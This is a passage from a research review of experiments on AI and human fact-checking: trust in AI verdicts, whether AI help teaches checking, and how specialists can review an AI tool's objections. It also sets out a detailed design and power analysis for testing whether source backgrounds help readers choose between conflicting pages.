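These experiments don't give good grounds for saying that people trust AI fact-checkers more or less than human ones. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, fact-checks by people raised belief discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's had no clear effect. But the human fact-checks were also more informative. Most of their benefit came from a 16-point increase in belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT had usually failed to confirm. The researchers also didn't tell participants that people had written those fact-checks,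 so the difference is not evidence of greater trust in human authors.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an "AI-generated" label made people see a news article as slightly less accurate. In Hoq and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's verdicts made participants more willing to share headlines. Neither study compared AI with human fact-checkers. In Warren and colleagues' survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, AI users rated chatbot answers 3.39 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness, but the researchers didn't ask them to rate human fact-checkers on either measure.

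Even a clear preference for one or the other would be weak evidence of whether people use verdicts well. It matters more whether they rely on a verdict more when it is correct. A user who trusts a tool moderately gains nothing from that caution if they accept its right and wrong answers at the same rate.

### Whether AI help teaches people to check

A tool might be worth using despite occasional errors if it taught people to check claims themselves. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested this with a fact-checking system of the same name. The system finds earlier fact-checks, searches for evidence on both sides and displays outlets' MBFC ratings.

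The researchers randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group explored the evidence with Althea step by step, another read its verdict with a summary of the evidence, and a control group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people, who checked the claims themselves using any websites or tools. About ten days afterwards, participants judged claims, some of them new to everyone, without Althea's help.

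| | Accuracy right after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Read Althea's verdict and summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Searched for themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped a great deal while people were using it. However, the claims came from collections of published fact-checks. When Althea found a professional fact-checker's verdict, the summary included it, so participants could often copy the published answer. They would have less to copy if nobody had already checked the claim.

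Ten days later, people who had used Althea were no better at judging new claims than people who had read unrelated news. Those who returned had also forgotten much of what they had learned about the original claims, and their accuracy on these fell from about 85% to 58% in both Althea groups. These comparisons are fairly strong because the researchers assigned the groups at random. They suggest that one session with the tool neither taught people to check claims nor made them worse at it.

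The evidence that people learn more by searching for themselves is much weaker. The researchers recruited that group separately, and only 46% of its members returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who returned may have been more capable or motivated. If those who dropped out would have averaged about 47%, the whole group would have scored no better than the people who read unrelated news, who averaged 61%. Some members may also have looked up the new claims, because the researchers had invited them to use any website in the first session. The researchers did not record what they consulted.

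Churina and colleagues suggest that people remember more when they have to work out an answer themselves. This is plausible and fits other research on learning, but testing it would need a randomised comparison. Participants also liked searching alone much less, rating its second session 3.5 out of 5 and all other sessions at least 4.4.

### Letting specialists review an AI's objections

People can also reach their own verdict before seeing the tool's. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this with PhD-level specialists, who checked claims from long AI-written reports on research questions in their own fields. To measure the specialists' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, 120 with a planted error and 23 left correct.

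Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors, even though they knew their full payment depended on hidden tests. Checking one of these claims can take hours, so they may have missed errors for lack of time as well as knowledge.

An AI tool then checked the same claims. Where it disagreed with a specialist, the specialist read its reasons and evidence and decided whether to change the verdict. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of claims:

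| Specialist's first verdict | Tool's verdict | Claims | Specialist right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| **All claims** | | **143** | **115 (80.4%)** |

The tool alone was right about 104 claims, or 73%, so the specialists and the tool did better together than either separately. The specialists accepted most of the tool's good objections and resisted most of its bad ones. When they had been right and the tool was wrong, they changed to the wrong verdict in only 4 of 23 cases.

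Huang and colleagues' participants may have resisted because they had already formed their own view, or because they knew the subject and had time to read the evidence. The study did not separate these explanations. Si and colleagues' participants accepted about two thirds of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. They had no expert knowledge and had not reached a verdict of their own beforehand.

After two more rounds with stronger tools, the specialists' accuracy reached 90.9%, or 130 of the 143 claims. Better tools account for some of the improvement, but the specialists also had more time to think in each round, and no comparison group reviewed its verdicts without AI. Because 84% of the test claims contained planted errors, the specialists would have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show how many correct claims they would wrongly reject in a more ordinary collection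 of claims.

These results suggest that a person and a tool can each judge a claim separately, and the person can then concentrate on the claims where the two disagree. This saved effort in Huang and colleagues' project. The specialists initially worked on all 621 claims in the main test set, but on only 361, 247 and 182 in the three review rounds, which together took about a third of their total time. Reviewing a random three quarters of the disagreements would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, almost as high as reviewing them all.

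The main weakness of this approach is that the specialist and the tool can agree on a wrong verdict. After the first review, 16 of the 28 remaining mistakes were on claims that both had judged wrongly. If they both rely on the same misleading article, they will probably agree, and nobody will look at the claim again. Checking a few of the agreed verdicts would help show how often this happens. The approach also takes longer than accepting the tool's answer, and the experiment didn't test it with ordinary readers or with pairs of conflicting news articles.

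### How accurate current tools are

The accuracy of fact-checking tools varies greatly with their design and the claims they check. Huang and colleagues compared several tools on the 621 claims from their main test set:

| Tool | Underlying model | Accuracy | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Supported claims it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 72% | 37% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 76% | 41% |
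| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 67% | 99% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 86% | 88% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 88% | 92% |

VeriScore and SAFE did worse than a tool that accepted every claim, which would have been right about 59% of the time. They compare claims with short search extracts and often reject a correct claim because no single extract confirms it. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every supported claim but caught fewer than a third of the unsupported ones. DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built themselves, reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. With GPT-4.1, it cost about $1.16 per claim.

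DeepFact-Eval's scores may be slightly too high, because both versions in the table had helped specialists revise the answers that the researchers then used to test them. On two older collections, the GPT-4.1 version agreed with the published labels for 85% and 82% of the claims. The researchers re-examined the disagreements, found that many of the labels seemed wrong or ambiguous, and raised these figures to 95% and 93%. But they didn't re-examine the claims where the tool and the label agreed, and both may sometimes have been wrong, so this correction could only raise the scores.

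GPT-5 is from 2025, and the best tools of late 2026 are probably more accurate. A tool that is 80% to 90% accurate is already above the level at which people in the earlier experiments did better on average with explanations than with passages. It still gets one in every five to ten claims wrong, and people who see only its explanation may miss most of these mistakes.

Fact-checking tools do much worse when the evidence is mixed or insufficient. Churina and colleagues tested Althea on AVeriTeC, one of the collections behind CONFACT. Its F1 score was 0.80 for refuted claims and 0.68 for supported ones, but only 0.23 for claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. The three comparison systems scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on those claims. With only 73 such claims, the exact figures are uncertain, but none of the systems could reliably recognise when the evidence did not settle a claim.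 When the researchers tried two claims of mixed truth on Althea, Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's search tools, every tool gave a simple true-or-false answer.

The CoVer system's 88% accuracy on CONFACT doesn't contradict this, because CONFACT leaves out the claims that AVeriTeC labels as having conflicting or insufficient evidence.

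## How to test whether a source background helps

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that could show whether a source background helps people choose between contradictory pages. Such an experiment would need several hundred participants, several dozen claims and at least five conditions. That size is realistic, since many of the experiments with headlines and AI verdicts had more participants. The design needs as much care as the size, because even in a very large study, general suspicion can look like better judgement.

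### Choosing the claims

Researchers should use equal numbers of true and false claims, so that people can't raise their overall accuracy just by doubting every claim more. The mix also has to be the same in every condition. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (Butler, Prike and Ecker, 2024) cites research in which people who saw mostly true items were more likely to accept false ones, and people who saw mostly false items were more likely to reject true ones.

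How researchers find claims can change the result. Most of the studies in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* took their false headlines from fact-checking websites, and their participants tended to be too sceptical. Three papers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and their participants were too trusting and worse at telling true from false. To draw conclusions about everyday searches, a team should therefore start from claims that people actually look up.

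Butler and colleagues always showed true headlines with mainstream outlets and false ones with disreputable outlets. This suited their study, which tested reminders to think about accuracy. In a test of source backgrounds, the same pairing would let anyone who followed the outlets' ratings get every answer right, so such a test needs some true claims from badly rated outlets and some false ones from well-rated outlets.

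For example, a team could choose 40 true and 40 false claims so that the better-rated outlet is right on 30 of each. Someone who always sided with that outlet would score 75%, and someone who called every claim false would score 50%. The 75% is an arbitrary choice, and the measured benefit of source backgrounds depends heavily on it. To estimate the benefit in practice, the team should first measure how often the better-rated outlet is right in a sample of real searches.

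The claims also need a pretest. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) present a pretest of headlines as an example of good practice in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*. Here, a pretest would reveal claims that nearly everybody judges correctly without help, so a source background could barely improve the score on them.

### Confirming the conflict and the correct answer

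Two people should independently read each pair of pages and decide whether one supports the claim and the other refutes it. They should not see the outlets' ratings or a language model's labels, which could influence their decisions. They should also check that the pages concern the same event and period and can't both be right.

If one of the pages is the fact-check that supplied the correct answer, participants can copy its verdict. The team should replace that page or analyse such claims separately. It should also save a copy of every page, as Ge and colleagues did, so all participants see the same text.

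The correct answer for each article must not depend on its outlet's rating. Aslett and colleagues took their answers from professional fact-checkers and included true articles from low-quality outlets, so an outlet's poor reputation didn't automatically mean its article was false.

A background can also reveal the answer. MBFC's reports list failed fact-checks, and a model that writes a background searches for them too. If the tested claim is among them, participants can read the verdict in the background. Researchers should use reports from before the claim appeared, or remove every mention of it from the backgrounds.

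Researchers should recheck which claims are true and which are false before the experiment starts. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, the researchers realised only afterwards that one of their 15 "false" headlines, about bats as the source of the virus, was misleading or unverified rather than untrue. Removing it didn't change their results, but one doubtful label can matter more when the expected effect is small.

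### Participants and outside searches

The participants should resemble the people who will use the backgrounds. Professional fact-checkers already know many outlets, so they may gain less than the general public. A result from one group may therefore not hold for the other. At the end of the study, researchers can ask participants which outlets they already knew, then check whether the backgrounds helped more with unfamiliar ones.

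Researchers should decide before the experiment whose answers to exclude. Otherwise they can choose, even unintentionally, the exclusions that give the result they hoped for. Butler and colleagues published their main exclusion rules in advance and removed 114 of 1,501 participants, mostly for moving through the posts too quickly.

Asking people not to search the web isn't enough, since some of Schlichtkrull's participants searched anyway. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers can show saved pages on offline computers in a supervised room. In an online study, they can let people search and record what they find, which is closer to ordinary use, where a background may replace a search.

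Recordings of participants' browsing may be missing more often in one group than in another. Aslett and colleagues' browser extension captured data for 91% of the control group's judgements of false articles but only 73% of the search group's, probably for technical reasons. Dropping everyone without a recording might have made the two groups less comparable, so the researchers kept all participants in the main comparison and used the recordings only to study search results.

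### Five conditions

| Text beside each article | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how people do without help |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Shows the effect of extra reading and of thinking about the outlet |
| Curated background | Shows, compared with irrelevant text, what the information adds |
| Generated background for the same outlets | Shows, compared with the curated text, whether a model's version is as useful |
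| Deliberately wrong background | Shows how far people follow bad information |

One group could read irrelevant text about the outlet, such as a description of its offices or the history of its logo. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether people improved because of the facts in a background or because any text about the outlet made them more careful. In Celadin and colleagues' experiment, at least half of the improvement from star ratings also appeared on headlines without stars.

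Researchers could create wrong backgrounds by swapping the reliability information of the two outlets in each pair, much as Hoq and colleagues reversed political labels. Swapping whole descriptions would be too obvious, since few readers would believe that the Iranian government owns the BBC. Participants should learn the truth as soon as they finish.

Suppose people score 50% without help, and the better-rated outlet is right about 75% of the claims. If they follow the correct background on 40% of claims and otherwise decide as before, they will score 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%, or 60%. If they follow swapped backgrounds equally often, they will score 40%. If neither version changes their scores, they are probably ignoring the backgrounds.

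A hybrid condition can't replace the generated one. MBFC covers popular outlets best, so the curated texts in a hybrid condition mostly describe well-known outlets, while the generated texts mostly describe obscure ones. Suppose people judge 60% of claims correctly when they know the outlets and 45% when they don't, regardless of which background they read. The generated texts would then look up to 15 points worse, even if who wrote the text made no difference.

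Researchers can avoid this by choosing only outlets that MBFC covers and comparing MBFC's background for each with one that a model writes without access to MBFC. For outlets that MBFC doesn't cover, they can compare generated backgrounds with no background, or pay people to write curated ones. When two backgrounds are compared, they should be about the same length, unless the aim is to compare them as readers would normally see them.

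### Who wrote the text and who readers think wrote it

Readers may do worse with an AI-generated background because it contains mistakes, or because the label "written by AI" makes them ignore it. These problems have different solutions, so researchers should vary the actual author and the label separately. Whether a person or a language model wrote the background, half of its readers could be told that a person wrote it and half that a language model did. Researchers can then measure the effect of the writing by comparing the two texts under the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing the same text under both labels.

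Other research suggests that the effect of AI writing can differ from the effect of disclosing it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers preferred news articles with a declared human author, even when computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility without a label. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues showed 214 people unlabelled posts. AI editing had no detectable effect on how trustworthy the posts seemed, and participants could barely tell which ones AI had edited. The researchers recommend using unlabelled AI text to measure the effect of AI itself, and labelled text to measure the effect of disclosure.

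Half of the labels in the full design are false, which some ethics committees may not accept. A simpler design uses only true labels. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment on editing scientific abstracts, participants worked with a human-written or an AI-generated abstract, and some of them were told which it was. A similar test of source backgrounds would show how a true label changes people's use of each text, but not how they would treat a model's text if they thought a person had written it.

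### How many judgements the study needs

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. When accuracy is near 50%, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*² = 3.92 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in accuracy, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Halving the difference quadruples the number of judgements.

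Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person judges *m* claims and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of *r*, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten claims per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

| Difference to detect | Independent judgements per condition | After multiplying by 1.9 | People per condition |
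|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 745 | 75 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 2,979 | 298 |
| 0.89 points | about 49,500 | about 94,000 | about 9,400 |

The last row shows the gain that Ge and colleagues reported for curated backgrounds in a test with four people. A gain that small would hardly justify the time it takes to read a background, so a new study should look for a difference of 5 or 10 points.

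The table covers one comparison. A team making four comparisons can keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5% by testing each at the 1.25% level, which requires about 42% more judgements. It could instead choose one main comparison in advance, such as curated background against irrelevant text, and treat the others as exploratory.

### Using the same people in several conditions

If every participant takes part in every condition, differences in general ability mostly cancel out, and the correlation between a person's judgements reduces the number of judgements needed. Detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions then takes about 392 × 0.9, or 353, judgements in each. If each person judges five claims per condition, the study needs 71 people in total instead of 150. This assumes that a background helps everyone about equally.

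No participant should judge the same claim twice, because they may remember their first answer. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a counterbalanced design that avoids this repetition. One group judges the first half of the claims with a background and the second half without, and another group does the reverse. Every claim then appears in both conditions, so differences in difficulty between claims can't favour either one. With five conditions, the researchers would divide the claims into five sets and rotate the sets through the conditions from group to group.

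The drawback is that one condition can affect the next. For example, a participant who notices a deliberately wrong background may distrust all the later ones. Giving each participant only one kind of background avoids this but requires more participants.

### Why extra participants can't replace extra claims

The factor of 1.9 allows for differences between people, but a background may also help more with some claims than with others. Suppose it raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on half of all claims and lowers it by 10 on the rest. The average gain is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 20 across claims. In a study with 20 claims, the choice of claims alone gives this average a standard error of 20/√20, or 4.5 points. For 80% power, the total standard error can be at most 10/2.8, or 3.6 points, so 20 claims are too few, however many people take part.

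The table below shows how many people each condition needs to detect the 10-point gain, if each person judges ten claims in a single condition:

| Claims in the study | People per condition |
|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough (power stays below about 61%) |
| 40 | 345 |
| 80 | 123 |
| 160 | 93 |

With 80 claims, the study would need about 615 people in total if each person took part in only one of the five conditions, or about 290 if everyone took part in all five. No participant has to judge all 80 claims. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing the material among groups of participants when each response takes a lot of effort, as reading two articles does.

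Judd and colleagues show that this limit on power applies to many kinds of experiment, and that researchers often overlook it. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge. An analysis that ignores differences between items also produces too many false positives, because an effect that depends on a few unusual items looks like a general one. Joos and colleagues used only six original posts and found that the choice of post explained much more of the variation in ratings than AI editing did.

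The analysis should use every individual judgement and treat both people and claims as samples from larger groups. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the model should be logistic. In R, its formula is `correct ~ condition + (condition | person) + (condition | claim)`. The two terms in brackets let accuracy and the effect of a background vary between people and between claims. If the same few outlets appear in many claims, the model needs a similar term for outlets.

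Before recruiting, researchers can simulate the experiment. They choose plausible values for the effect and the variation, generate artificial data many times, and count how often the analysis detects the effect. *Power Analyses*, a set of workshop materials, explains how to do this for designs with both participants and items. A small pilot is a poor guide to these values. Joos and colleagues based their simulation on a 20-person pilot in which AI-edited posts scored higher, but the difference disappeared in the main study.

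### What to report

For each condition, a published study should give:

- the numbers of right, wrong and "unsure" answers, separately for true and false claims
- the same numbers according to whether the background was accurate, and whether it favoured the outlet that was right
- participants' confidence in their right and wrong verdicts
- the time they took per claim
- their trust in the backgrounds
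- the number of people who dropped out, searched elsewhere or met a rule for exclusion.

The three counts are needed because a background can change how often people answer. If people answer more often, they may give more right verdicts and also more wrong ones, as Carla did compared with Ana in the earlier example, and a single percentage would not show this. If participants also give a best guess after each "unsure", the main comparison can count every judgement as right or wrong, as the sample-size calculation assumes.

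An accurate background can still favour the wrong side, for example when a careful newspaper gets a story wrong. If people do badly in such cases, better-written backgrounds won't help, and readers need advice on when to disbelieve a reputable source. If they do badly because the backgrounds contain errors, those errors should be corrected. The team should check each background against original documents before the experiment, so that the results can't influence which ones it counts as accurate.

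Confidence ratings can also help measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, participants said whether they believed each item, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Together, the two answers form an eight-step scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Researchers can calculate how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and the figure stays roughly the same if people become more doubtful of all claims.

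*Re-examining the bad news game* uses this method, called ROC analysis, to reanalyse earlier experiments with Bad News, a game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call news false without making them better at telling true from false.

Trust ratings can't replace a measure of accuracy. In Joos and colleagues' experiment, readers rated posts 0.23 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale when the AI had been told to add an idea that wasn't in the original than when it had simply refined the post. Nobody had verified the added ideas. Invented details in a source's background could likewise increase readers' trust.

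Other teams should repeat the experiment with new claims as well as new people. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this because the first result may depend on quirks of the original material. It adds that a replication often needs more items than the original study had.
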